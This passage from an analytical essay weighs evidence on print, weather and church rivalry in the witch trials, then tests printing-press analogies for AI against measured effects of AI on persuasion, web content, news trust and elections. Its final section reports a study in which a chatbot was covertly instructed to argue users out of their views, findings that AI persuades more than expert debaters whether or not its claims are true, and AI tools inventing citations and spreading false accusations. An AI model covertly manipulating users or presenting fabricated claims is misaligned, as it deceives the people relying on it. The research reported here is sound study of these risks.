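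The cases are also not independent. In a debate at Leipzig in 1519, Luther's opponent accused him of repeating Hus's errors, and Luther answered that some of Hus's condemned teachings were truly Christian. The next year, after reading Hus's book on the church, he wrote to a friend that they had all been Hussites without knowing it. The pope set up the Roman Inquisition in 1542 because he had seen Protestantism spread through much of Germany, so the German Reformation may be part of the reason Italy stayed Catholic.

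## Witch trials, where print and weather have both been tested

Few statistical studies have considered both print and climate. Rubin's comparison of cities has no data on weather, and Zhang and colleagues' study of climate and war has none on print or religion. Rubin could therefore have attributed effects of weather to print, and Zhang and colleagues could have made the opposite mistake. Witch trials are an exception, because researchers have tested both explanations on them, along with a third, competition between churches.

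In a witch trial, a court charged someone, usually a poor woman and often a widow, with doing harm by magic. For much of the Middle Ages, church leaders denied that such magic was possible. In the fifteenth century, scholars developed a theory that witches made pacts with the Devil and belonged to a vast conspiracy against Christian society. Between about 1400 and 1750, European courts tried roughly 90,000 to 110,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them.

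For *Witch Trials* (2017), the economists Peter Leeson and Jacob Russ collected records of 43,240 people prosecuted for witchcraft in 21 countries. Sixty per cent of all prosecutions took place between 1560 and 1630, and more than half took place within 300 miles of Strasbourg.

### The Hammer of Witches

The most famous handbook for witch-hunters, the *Malleus Maleficarum* (*Hammer of Witches*), first appeared in Speyer in 1486 or 1487. Its author, the inquisitor Heinrich Kramer, had met opposition from other churchmen and wanted to prove them wrong. He combined the new theory of witchcraft with practical advice on interrogating and convicting suspects, and wrote for secular judges as well as inquisitors. One chapter explained how witches raised hailstorms. Printers in nine cities issued 28 editions, when most books had only one.

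The sociologists Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, tested whether the *Malleus* helped to spread witch trials. They followed 553 towns and cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, year by year from 1400 to 1650. About a quarter held a trial at some point. They tried to predict each city's first trial rather than its number of deaths, because their theory is about when cities took up witch-hunting. For each year, they counted the editions of the *Malleus* from the previous ten years, both as a simple total and weighted by how near the printers were. They also measured earlier trials elsewhere, trade links, religious battles, self-government, temperature and rainfall.

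When the total of recent editions was one standard deviation above average (2.8 instead of 1.1), a city's odds of holding its first trial that year were about 30% higher. But first trials were rare. A quarter of the 553 cities held one over 25 decades, which is between five and six a decade, and 30% more would be about seven. Doten-Snitker and colleagues call the association modest, although The India Forum (2025) describes it as a sharp rise in trials whenever new editions appeared.

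Even the modest figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The total of recent editions is the same for every city in a given year, so the result only means that first trials were more common when printers were reissuing the book. This happened in two periods, up to 1520 and from 1574 to 1620, and anything else that changed at the same times would look like an effect of print. Distance could have provided a better test, but cities near the printers were no more likely to start trials than cities far away. The sociologists answer that books were easy to carry long distances, and that they know where each edition was printed but not where the copies went. This is a fair defence, since Luther's pamphlets also spread too quickly for distance to matter much, but it leaves the case for print dependent on those two periods.

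Printers might also have reissued the *Malleus* because trials had created a market for it. Doten-Snitker and colleagues point out that only five of the nine printing cities held trials, and three of those five held none after 1489. This is evidence against local demand, but printers sold books well beyond their own cities.

The evidence that cities copied their neighbours is better. A city was more likely to hold its first trial if there had been trials nearby, and cities with more direct trade links also started sooner. People could spread the idea without a book. In 1484 a chaplain in Ravensburg brought in Kramer to help investigate women accused of causing storms and plague, and the court had two of them executed. The chaplain then got a better post in Isny, where he promoted a much larger hunt. He had learned the theory from Kramer before the *Malleus* existed. Willumsen's *A witchcraft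 triangle* traces similar ideas from Trier to North Berwick in Scotland and then to Vardø in Arctic Norway, and considers both oral and written routes.

### Blaming witches for the weather

The historian Wolfgang Behringer drew on archives to argue that people who had lost their harvest to bad weather looked for someone to blame and pressed the authorities for trials. In the Franconian town of Zeil, for example, peasants renewed their calls for persecution after an unusually cold May in 1626. *Witchcraft, Weather and Economic Growth in Renaissance Europe*, by the economist Emily Oster (2004), also cites this example. In a Bavarian case, the authorities ordered an official to investigate a woman because two men had seen her in a wood shortly before a storm. Behringer called witchcraft "the unique crime of the Little Ice Age" (quoted in News On 6, *Historian suggests climate change, witch persecutions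 linked*). The climate historian Christian Pfister (2007) supports his thesis.

Catalonia provides similar evidence. *Witch hunts, another consequence of climate change* (Duran, 2025) describes a six-day storm in November 1617 that destroyed crops, bridges and mills. In the district of Vallès, courts tried fifty women between 1614 and 1622 and executed at least 37. The historian Agustí Alcoberro found that most of the confessions extracted under torture describe only local storms, hail or fog, and that the accused had to put a value on the damage. But the trials had started by 1614, so the storm can't have caused all of them.

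Documents like these are good evidence of what people thought witches did. They are weaker evidence that bad weather made trials more common, since farmers must often have lost crops to hail without putting anyone on trial. Oster tested this with figures by decade for eleven regions, including Geneva, Scotland, Finland and Essex, between 1520 and 1770. She measured trials and temperatures relative to each region's own average. A decade one standard deviation colder than usual had about 0.2 standard deviations more trials. The effect was almost the same after she removed whatever all the regions shared in a given decade. This is reassuring, because the result can't come from one long coincidence between cold and trials, which was the problem with much of Tol and Wagner's evidence on war. (Her figure of up to a million executions is about twenty times too high, but the results don't depend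 on it.)

The effect is small, though, and temperature and the trend over time explain only about a tenth of the variation in trials. Several regions also share the same temperature series, and Germany, which had the most trials of any country, isn't in the data.

Cold weather alone was not enough to cause witch trials either. Oster dates the coldest periods to the 1590s and 1680–1730, but trials had become rare by 1700. Scientific American's *Medieval Witch Hunts Influenced by Climate Change* notes that places with strong governments had few or no trials, even in bad weather. In Scotland, trials seem to have been more common after good weather, perhaps because local elites could then afford them. Wijaczka's *The Impact of Climate Change on Witch Trials* also concludes that the influence of climate on ideas about witches varied by region.

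A VoxEU column objects that Europeans had suffered crop failures long before the witch craze, as in the Great Famine of the early fourteenth century. This does not rule out weather as a cause, because bad weather could lead to witch trials only if judges believed that witches could cause it, and fewer judges believed this in the fourteenth century. Kramer's chapter on hailstorms may have helped to persuade more of them, in which case print made bad weather more likely to lead to trials.

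### Churches in competition

Leeson and Russ explain the trials as a form of advertising. Where Catholics and Protestants competed for the same people, each church could win support by prosecuting witches, which showed that it would protect people from the Devil. In 1628, for example, Protestants in Wertheim petitioned their count to prosecute more witches because Catholic Würzburg and Bamberg were already doing so. Where the Catholic Church was secure, as in Spain and Italy, it could suppress its rivals directly and had less need to win support through trials.

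Nobody recorded how hard the churches were competing in each place, so the economists used religious battles as a substitute, counting 424 between 1522 and 1654. Each additional battle in a country in a given decade was associated with about 8% more people tried, or 3% after allowing for lasting differences between countries. Trials in a given decade were not associated with battles in later decades, as expected if conflict led to trials rather than the reverse.

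They then repeated Oster's test for seven countries, with and without Germany. A one-standard-deviation increase in battles was associated with 27–46% more people tried. A one-standard-deviation fall in temperature was associated with 8–16% more, which was not statistically significant. They concluded that weather mattered much less than religious competition, but wrote that their result does not "disprove" the weather explanation.

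The repeat hardly counts against an effect of weather. With Germany included, the margin of error for the effect of a colder decade runs from about 12% fewer people tried to 56% more, so the effect of cold could be as large as that of battles. The margin is probably wide because the economists did not adjust for lasting differences between countries in this test. Oster compared each region with its own average, so it didn't matter that Switzerland tried far more people than Finland. In the repeat, such differences could easily hide a smaller effect of the weather.

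Battles are also a doubtful measure of competition. The economists themselves say that trials peaked around 1590 and 1610, in the middle of a lull in religious fighting. They reasonably describe the lull as a cold war between the churches, but that means counting battles doesn't capture the competition when it should have mattered most. Switzerland had nearly a quarter of the people tried but only four of the battles. The list also includes the German Peasants' War, in which Lutheran and Catholic princes fought on the same side.

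Spain may fit the theory less well than Leeson and Russ thought. Their records include only one death there, but Duran reports more than a thousand documented executions in Catalonia alone. Civil courts held most of the Catalan trials, and the Spanish Inquisition's restraint did not protect the accused in those courts. If Duran's figure is right, a region with almost no Protestants had a large witch hunt that competition between churches can't explain.

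### Which findings conflict

The table compares the three statistical studies. Only one of them includes both print and weather.

| Study | Places and dates | Outcome | Print | Weather | Religious battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oster | 11 regions, 1520–1770 | Trials per decade | Not tested | More trials in colder decades | Not tested |
| Leeson and Russ | Up to 21 countries, 1500–1699 | People tried per decade | Not tested | No reliable effect | More people tried |
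| Doten-Snitker and colleagues | 553 cities, 1400–1650 | A city's first trial | More first trials after new editions | No reliable effect | Mixed |

The findings conflict mainly over weather. Doten-Snitker and colleagues found no link between first trials and unusual temperature or rainfall in the previous growing season. But their weather data come from a climate model rather than tree rings or diaries. Such a model can reproduce the broad effects of volcanic eruptions or changes in the sun, but its cold summers may not fall in the years when Europe had them, so it is a poor way to test whether a town held a trial after a bad harvest. The study also leaves out villages, where people depended most directly on the harvest. Oster's finding therefore holds up better than the two later studies suggest, at least outside Germany.

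Otherwise the findings are compatible. Judges may have learned from Kramer how to convict a witch, villagers may have demanded a trial because of a ruined harvest, and the ruler may have followed a rival's example in allowing one. Doten-Snitker and colleagues say they meant to add print to the existing explanations, not to replace them. A better test would combine German trial records, including those from villages, with temperatures estimated from tree rings. It could also use owners' inscriptions in the more than 800 surviving copies of the *Malleus* to identify which towns had the book.

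### Harari's warning

In *Nexus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2024) uses the witch hunts to argue against what he calls the naive view of information, that a freer flow of information leads people towards the truth. According to Current (2025), Harari argues that the presses behind the Reformation and the Scientific Revolution also drove the witch hunts, and that Kramer's book far outsold Copernicus's. Bellamy (2024), in *Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus*, also reports that Harari gives witch-hunting texts a pivotal role. In an essay for Religion News Service, a scholar who teaches about witchcraft and digital ethics compares the spread of these ideas to that of a viral conspiracy theory.

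Harari is right that printing does not favour true ideas over false ones. Kramer's book about witches had gone through about fourteen editions by 1520, while Copernicus's did not reach its second until 1566. But those editions do not show that the book caused people to hunt witches, and the dates fit poorly with the claim that printing drove the trials. Trials were rare around 1500, and Oster describes a lull of about seventy years before 1560. Some cities may have held their first small trials in this period, but there was no great wave of persecution.

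The number of people tried then rose steeply from about 1555, when no printer had issued the *Malleus* for some 35 years. The next edition appeared in 1574, more than a decade after one of the early large hunts, at Wiesensteig in 1562–63. So the second burst of printing can't have started the surge in trials, and was probably partly a response to it.

The *Malleus* could have influenced the trials even though they peaked more than seventy years after it was published. It had become the standard work on witchcraft in Central European libraries by the 1520s. Emperor Charles V's criminal code of 1532 made harmful magic a capital offence, and authorities in Trier used Kramer's book to justify trials in the early 1580s. Ideas that spread through law codes and the training of officials could take two generations to take full effect. But in those two generations Europe also went through the Reformation,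 religious wars and the start of a colder period, any of which could explain why the same book had so little effect before. The sociologists' results don't show whether the book had such a delayed effect, because their main analysis counts only editions from the previous ten years.

Courts in the western Alps were already holding modest numbers of witch trials in the early fifteenth century, decades before Gutenberg. So print was not necessary for witch-hunting, though it may have been necessary for hunts on the later scale. The comparison with a viral falsehood is also misleading, because an online rumour can reach millions of people in days, while a witch trial needed a court willing to hold it. Courts differed greatly in their willingness. In Doten-Snitker and colleagues' data, the odds of holding a first trial were nearly six times as high for free and imperial cities as for other cities,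 and members of the Hanseatic League had 82% lower odds than non-members.

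## The printing press in present-day arguments about AI

Harari's warning is one of several arguments that use the history of the printing press to draw conclusions about AI. Their conclusions differ, and some would still hold even if printing had nothing to do with the religious wars, so each argument needs checking against the part of the history it uses.

### Disorder before benefit

Writers were using the popular story as a lesson about technology well before chatbots. In *This is what Martin Luther tells us about today's technological disruption* (2017), Nicholas Davis pointed out that Luther had asked for a scholarly debate and got a bitter battle instead. Davis wanted people to find ways for new technologies to support constructive argument. He cited Rubin's large estimate for 1530 as evidence for the power of print, but that estimate depends on the doubtful Mainz instrument.

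In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that he would take the printing press "in a heartbeat", despite the disorder that followed. He thought it had enabled the scientific and industrial revolutions, and suggested that its effects also included the Wars of Religion and the "bloody 17th century". Most living Americans, he wrote, had spent their lives "outside of history", without radical technological change, and AI would end that. Because nobody in Gutenberg's time foresaw the effects of the press, he recommended "radical agnosticism" about AI, arguing that every specific scenario is unlikely, including the catastrophic ones.

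The evidence gives little support to the premise that print brought on the wars of the seventeenth century, but Cowen's recommendation doesn't depend on it. If the press did not cause the wars, it brought the same benefits with less harm, and only his warning about upheaval gets weaker. His other premise, that nobody could predict the effects of print, is better supported, although Cologne's authorities expected enough trouble to start censoring books thirty years before Luther. But if such effects are unpredictable, he should also be less sure that the good from AI will "considerably outweigh the bad". And most of the benefits of print went to people born much later, not to those who lived through the wars, such as the residents of Magdeburg, which was sacked in 1631.

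*Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that uncertainty about the distant future does not answer technical arguments about immediate effects. An engineer can predict that a certain reactor design might melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society. This seems right, so arguments about how AI systems behave need their own answers. In a later interview, quoted in The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen*, Cowen said he had never been convinced that AI would "rise up and destroy the world".

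Since writing about the witch hunts, Harari has also repeated part of the popular story. In *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (2026), an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, he described the Thirty Years' War, "to make a long story short", as a war between Protestants and Catholics. The alliances that Wilson describes don't fit that summary. But Harari's case about AI now depends much less on such precedents. He argues, as he did at Davos in January according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), that AI is an agent, while every earlier technology was a tool. If he is right, the press is a poor guide to AI. In the interview with Klein, he compared AI to a wave of immigrants instead.

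### Knowledge without understanding

In *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution* (The Wall Street Journal, February 2023), former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher were more interested in how people come to know things. They argued that print let scholars share and repeat each other's findings, and that this produced the scientific method, in which others can test and teach each step. AI, they argued, gives the answer without the steps, so human knowledge grows while human understanding does not. When they asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, it gave one real title with the wrong date and invented the other five. They feared that people would learn to obey such a machine, and even that it might revive "mystic religiosity".

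Their historical premise is that print produced modern science and weakened religion. A New Savanna blog post from that April objects bluntly in its title, *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023). The evidence supports only the weaker claim that print helped make modern science possible. Early printers mostly reissued old texts, and in its first century print seems to have increased religious argument among Europeans. The worry that people will accept AI answers they cannot check doesn't depend on this history, and we can test it by studying people who use AI. Kissinger died later in 2023. Schmidt has since turned to rivalry between states, and in 2025 he proposed a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence.

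Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, make the argument more exact by comparing AI with the index rather than the press. An index or a library catalogue points to a source, which the reader can open and judge. A language model blends patterns from all its training text into a finished answer, so claims from a scientific paper and a chat forum can come out in the same prose. Letting the model search for documents and cite them restores only part of the link to the source, because the model still rewrites what it finds.

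Qadri and colleagues call this loss *structural* because it follows from how the technology works. A *contingent* effect depends on choices that people could have made differently. Their example is the split in the Catholic Church, which needed translators and friendly princes as well as presses, and the contrast between Germany and Italy supports it. Their example of a structural effect is less secure. They say that the press produced thousands of perfectly identical texts and ended copying errors for good, but Johns showed how much work it took to make printed books reliable. People may have similarly mistaken a contingent effect of AI for a structural one. Qadri and colleagues ask whether AI is opaque by nature or because companies haven't invested enough in making it intelligible.

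### Regulators and resisters

Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US communications regulator, argues in his Brookings article that governments should supervise what AI does, because they cannot control a technology that anyone can copy. He points to Pope Leo X, who in 1515 banned publishing any book without the church's approval. Wheeler calls the method ham-handed but thinks the pope was right to focus on effects.

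The precedent is a strange choice, since printers in several cities were selling Luther's writings two years later. Supervision of this kind worked only where rulers wanted to enforce it, as they did in Spain and Italy but not in much of Germany. Wheeler's argument also depends on the premise that upheaval lasts until institutions catch up. The evidence for this is mixed. Guilds and booksellers eventually made print more trustworthy, but the Peace of Augsburg calmed Germany by settling the rights of princes, not by regulating printers.

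The journalist Jeff Jarvis draws gentler lessons in the World Economic Forum's *The Gutenberg Parenthesis* (2024), and denies that history repeats itself. Readers at first distrusted print, he says, because anybody could print a pamphlet. Luther's trouble with pirated sermons supports this point. The essay, the modern novel and the newspaper appeared only around 1600, once people had stopped noticing the technology. When asked about controlling AI, Jarvis replied, "Well, why do you want to?" He would rather bring historians, anthropologists and philosophers into the discussion. That may be good advice, but a government can't work out what to do next year from 150 years of slow experiment with print.

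Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* comes close to the view that there is little point in resisting AI because resistance to new technology always fails. Its first example is Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe who petitioned the doge of Venice against printing in the early 1470s. De Strata complained that printers were impoverishing writers and selling Ovid to young girls, but the doge ignored him. The second is the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines in the 1810s. Britain had about a million textile workers, but no more than a few thousand were ever active Luddites, and the government sent some 12,000 soldiers against them. In both cases, far more people gained from cheap goods than lost their living. The article predicts that the backlash against AI will fail for the same reason, since legal software that hurts junior lawyers also lowers everyone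 else's legal fees.

This is false as a general claim about print. Official restrictions apparently helped to delay printing in Ottoman Turkish, and the Spanish Inquisition stamped out Protestant books without getting rid of presses. Unlike a monk with a petition, sultans and inquisitors could enforce their objections. The article admits that AI threatens lawyers, doctors and writers, who have much more political influence than the Luddites had. If the history of print is any guide, that influence could decide whether any resistance from them succeeds.

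### A technology like print, markets and bureaucracies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) make the most careful use of the comparison in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. They think large models are a new way for people to use what other people know, and that it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents in the making. They compare a model to a market price, which condenses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number. The number leaves out nearly everything, but strangers can use it to coordinate. Similarly, a language model condenses an enormous body of human writing into estimates of which words follow which, then generates new text from those estimates. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is indirectly drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote.

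This argument does not depend on the popular story. Farrell and colleagues say that eighteenth-century improvements in printing contributed to the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and they don't mention the religious wars. They also accept that a new cultural technology, such as Wikipedia, may have only limited effects. Their historical premise is that editors, peer review and libel law tempered the effects of print, and that people had to work hard to create such institutions. Johns's findings on the English book trade support this premise.

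The description of AI is harder to defend. *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), an earlier paper with the same approach, concluded that language models "are not innovators themselves". *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) contrasts this approach with research on AI as a source of new ideas. The best-known example from that research is a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo discovered the move by playing against itself, and estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would make it. AI models have since solved open problems in mathematics that people had worked on for decades, so they do more than pass on what is already known.

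In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi still call it a category error to think of large models as future agents with motives of their own, and describe AI as another stage in a "Long Industrial Revolution". New theorems from AI refute the claim that it only imitates, which removes much of its likeness to print. They don't refute Farrell and Shalizi's view of agency, because a system can invent things without wanting anything.

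### One revolution with many shocks

Ada Palmer, a historian of the Renaissance at the University of Chicago, defends the comparison on different grounds. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why Leonardo was a saboteur, Gutenberg went broke, and Florence was weird* (2026), she describes print as a single revolution that brought Europe new shocks for 150 years. Gutenberg could make hundreds of Bibles but had no way to distribute them. Printing became profitable only after printers moved to Venice, where they could give ten copies to each of thirty ships' captains, and after book fairs let them swap stock. Pamphlets came next, and then newspapers. Palmer argues that personal computers, phones, social media and language models are likewise all stages of one computer revolution. She also thinks demand for books came before the press, because a boom in library building from the 1410s had led inventors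 to look for cheaper ways to make them.

Her account explains the gap between Gutenberg and Luther well, though some details are doubtful. She says Gutenberg sold only seven of his 300 Bibles, but the future Pope Pius II reported in 1455 that buyers were waiting for every copy. She also says Luther's theses were in print in London within seventeen days, but the main catalogue of English printing lists nothing about Luther before 1521.

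A bigger problem with the succession of shocks is that if print produced a new one every decade or two for 150 years, any war or revolt in that time would have followed soon after a shock, whether or not print had anything to do with it. Palmer's scheme describes well how a technology spreads, but it can't show which upheavals the technology caused.

Palmer (2023), in *We are an information revolution species*, had drawn a reassuring conclusion from the same history. She wrote that people had always feared fake news and always learned to see through it, and that the danger lay in policy choices, not in AI itself. She added that democratising expression "always aids the democratization of power". "Always" is too strong, since much of the cheap print in Ming China helped men pass the emperor's examinations. On the podcast she stressed how badly people judge the changes around them. For example,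 French officials who raided an illegal bookshop during the Enlightenment let Voltaire's books pass but were furious about treatises on the Trinity.

### What a press could not do

A press copies text that someone has already written, so a thousand different pamphlets still had to be written one by one. A language model removes most of that work, so comparing it to the press understates how much varied text one person can now produce. The comparison also doesn't help predict whether that text will divide people. Eisenstein thought print made disagreements between books easier to notice, whereas Qadri and colleagues think AI smooths disagreements into a false consensus. Shalizi (2025) defends the comparison by pointing out that language models change how culture passes from one mind to another, as writing and printing did. That is a fair reason to put them in the same category, but it doesn't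 mean they will have the same effects.

Chatbots adapt to each user, unlike printed texts. The Twelve Articles could unite scattered rebel bands because every copy made much the same demands. Harari told Klein that a trusted friend who drops hints for months can change a person's mind when an article cannot, and that companies are now competing to provide AI friends of this kind. If he is right, comparing AI to the printing press understates AI's private influence on individuals. The comparison may also overstate the risk of mass revolt, because a million separate conversations don't produce a shared list of demands. Klein replied that AI might serve people better than social media does, since users can tell it what they want.

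A printing press did nothing until a pressman pulled the bar, whereas an AI system can take one instruction and carry out a long series of steps, such as writing, testing and correcting a program. Print is an uninformative comparison here because its history contains no machine that misunderstood or exceeded an order. Farrell and Shalizi reply that people have long mistaken bureaucracies and markets for beings with purposes. But bureaucracies do carry out orders, which makes them a better precedent than print. Ottoman officials helped to ruin Larende by demanding sheep during a drought, and they could do so without wishing the herders harm.

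Printing threatened scribes, who were a tiny part of the population. AI can do some of the work of lawyers, programmers, designers and accountants, and it can make discoveries, which presses could not do. The comparison with printing therefore understates both the harm and the benefit of AI. Goldstone's theory of revolutions may be more relevant than anything about print. If 110 qualified people compete for 100 good posts and AI eliminates ten, the number left without a post doubles from 10 to 20. Palmer replies in her 2023 essay that accountants survived the spreadsheet by doing more with it, and that a client who now needs ten hours of a lawyer's time may soon need only one. She adds that modern governments know how to build safety nets, which scribes did not have.

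*Ownership by a few firms.* Printers were hard to control because there were so many of them, and Palmer notes that they usually left town before the Inquisition arrived, since they employed the people who carried the news. In the Wall Street Journal, Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher expected a few organisations to control the largest AI models, because each costs over $1 billion to train. A government can find a few organisations more easily than it could find hundreds of printers. On this point, the comparison with printing overstates the risk of losing control of what circulates and understates the power of the owners. Wheeler replies, writing for Brookings, that AI is as open as Gutenberg's press was, with more than 8,000 generative models free to copy on one website. He is right about the open models, which make control much harder, but wrong about Gutenberg, whose circle kept its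 mix of metals secret. Dittmar and Seabold's work suggests that competition between firms matters as well as their number, because a printer with no rivals had less reason to print Luther.

The comparison with the printing press understates how little time people have to adapt to AI. More than a million people signed up for ChatGPT within days of its launch, whereas after fifty years of printing only about a quarter of the cities in Rubin's data had a press. But a forecaster can't shrink the 67 years from Gutenberg to Luther in proportion, because that delay also depended on when someone like Luther came along and whether a prince protected him. Palmer agreed in 2023 that this revolution "will be faster", but on the podcast she counted from the invention of the computer instead of the chatbot and found that the print and digital revolutions had moved at a similar pace. Either starting date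 is defensible, so the apparent speed of AI depends partly on which one the forecaster picks.

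## What has been measured of AI's social effects

If AI affects society as the popular story says the press did, persuasion should become easier, text should multiply, established authorities should weaken and people should become more divided. Researchers gathered evidence on all four predictions in 2025 and 2026.

### Fourteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people, that compared AI models with human persuaders. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They did not know whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

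Compared with the control group, ordinary people recruited online moved opinion by 4.7 points, elite debaters by 8.3 and AI by about 13. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and had a chance to win £1,000.

AI's advantage seems to have come from producing more text. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI's replies to the length and speed of human ones, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and whether the claims were true made surprisingly little difference.

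In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised 21 pence more per person than the control chat, and professional fundraisers raised about 7 pence more. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say, at least when the amount at stake is under a pound.

The effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again five to ten months later. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

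Other experiments found large immediate effects. Chen, Kalla and Le tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026). Opinions of candidates may be harder to shift than opinions of policies. In US trials described by PsyPost, a six-minute chat moved voters' support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100.

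### From one conversation to a whole society

A message persuades people only if they both receive it and accept it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. Most experiments pay participants to sit through the message, which guarantees that they receive it.

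Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens without that guarantee. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use a chatbot they had built. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

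Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point (uncertainty range −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points.

The covert chatbot rarely had a chance to argue. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, basic income came up in only 3.4% of its conversations, and four in ten users never saw it mentioned. The views of users who saw the argument still changed much less than those of users in the open conversation, perhaps because a passing mention is easy to ignore. Users of the covert chatbot also seem to have noticed that something was wrong, since they rated it as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

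The gap between 1 point and 21 somewhat exaggerates the difference between covert mentions and open conversation. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many of the covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey. Judging by Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, much of the 21-point effect would have faded too.

A rough calculation shows how a large effect on individuals can become a small effect on a society. Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, cite a survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Suppose they all had conversations as persuasive as those in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, all pushing in the same direction. Average opinion across the country would shift by about 1 point (0.08 × 12.9), or about 0.15 points when measured months later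 (0.08 × 1.9). The real effect was probably smaller, because people mostly asked chatbots for facts, and rival campaigns would partly cancel each other out.

A single point can still decide a close election, and campaigns can use AI to reach voters who never open a chatbot. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns in 2026 experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade. The eight-week study also tested only hidden persuasion, whereas Luther's readers chose to buy pamphlets openly written to convert them. If people turn to chatbots for political argument, the effects could be larger than Velez and colleagues found.

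### More text, on pages few people visit

AI-written text is now common online, but estimates of how common differ widely. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan et al., 2026) estimates that about 24% of webpages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith et al., 2026) found significant signs of AI in 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that the marketing firm Graphite counted about half of new articles as written mainly by AI, a share that had hardly changed since early 2025.

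Some of the disagreement comes from mixing old pages with new ones. When Bestvater and colleagues looked only at pages published after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, their figure rose from 10% to over a third. The gap between 10% and 24% more likely comes from how the studies handled detection errors. Detection software misses some AI text and wrongly flags some human writing. Visokay and colleagues corrected for these mistakes, while Bestvater and colleagues reported what one detector flagged. The age of the pages does not explain the gap, because both figures include old pages. Language does not explain it either, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

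Much of this text probably has few readers. Visokay and colleagues ranked websites by how many other well-connected sites link to them. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages on the highest-ranked sites, which include Harvard's and the Internet Archive's, and on 27.5% of pages on the lowest-ranked, which include small-business and personal sites. An advertisement for a small business adds to the amount of text online, but it won't provoke a dispute the way a pamphlet against the pope could.

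Newspapers are a better place to look for influence. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) used an AI detector on 186,507 articles from the summer of 2025. The detector flagged 9% as at least partly written by AI, but only 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000. Weather reports had the highest rate of any topic, but at three leading national papers, opinion pieces were about six times as likely as news articles to contain AI text (4.5% compared with 0.7%). The researchers checked 200 flagged articles by hand and found that only seven disclosed any use of AI.

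### Trust in news and the 2026 midterms

Trust in news has fallen, as we would expect from the comparison with print. In a survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 countries and territories, 37% said they trusted most news, the lowest figure since the series began in 2015, according to the University of Oxford.

Chatbots can't have caused much of this fall by replacing newspapers and broadcasters. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that only 1% call AI their main source. Press Gazette reports that weekly use isn't rising in Britain or the United States. AI could have damaged trust indirectly, by making people suspect that pictures and articles are fake, but the survey can't separate this effect from the many other reasons people distrust the news.

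People trust chatbots even less than they trust the news. Only 20% trust the news they get from chatbots, although 44% of people who use chatbots do. A third of those who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable, so some people are starting to use chatbots to judge other authorities. Some users still go to the original sources. In 27 countries and territories, 9% of people used chatbots for news and 4% said they always or often clicked through to the source, which is roughly four users in ten. People may overstate how often they do this, though, because it reflects well on them.

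The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a practical test of chatbots and AI fakes. In an audit that Bode and Groome describe, most chatbots correctly answered questions about when, where and how to vote 92–95% of the time, but accuracy was lower in Spanish. An error rate of 5–8% matters because a wrong answer could keep someone from voting. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes how Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false accusations from a Russia-linked video about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories. Some legitimate outlets published them.

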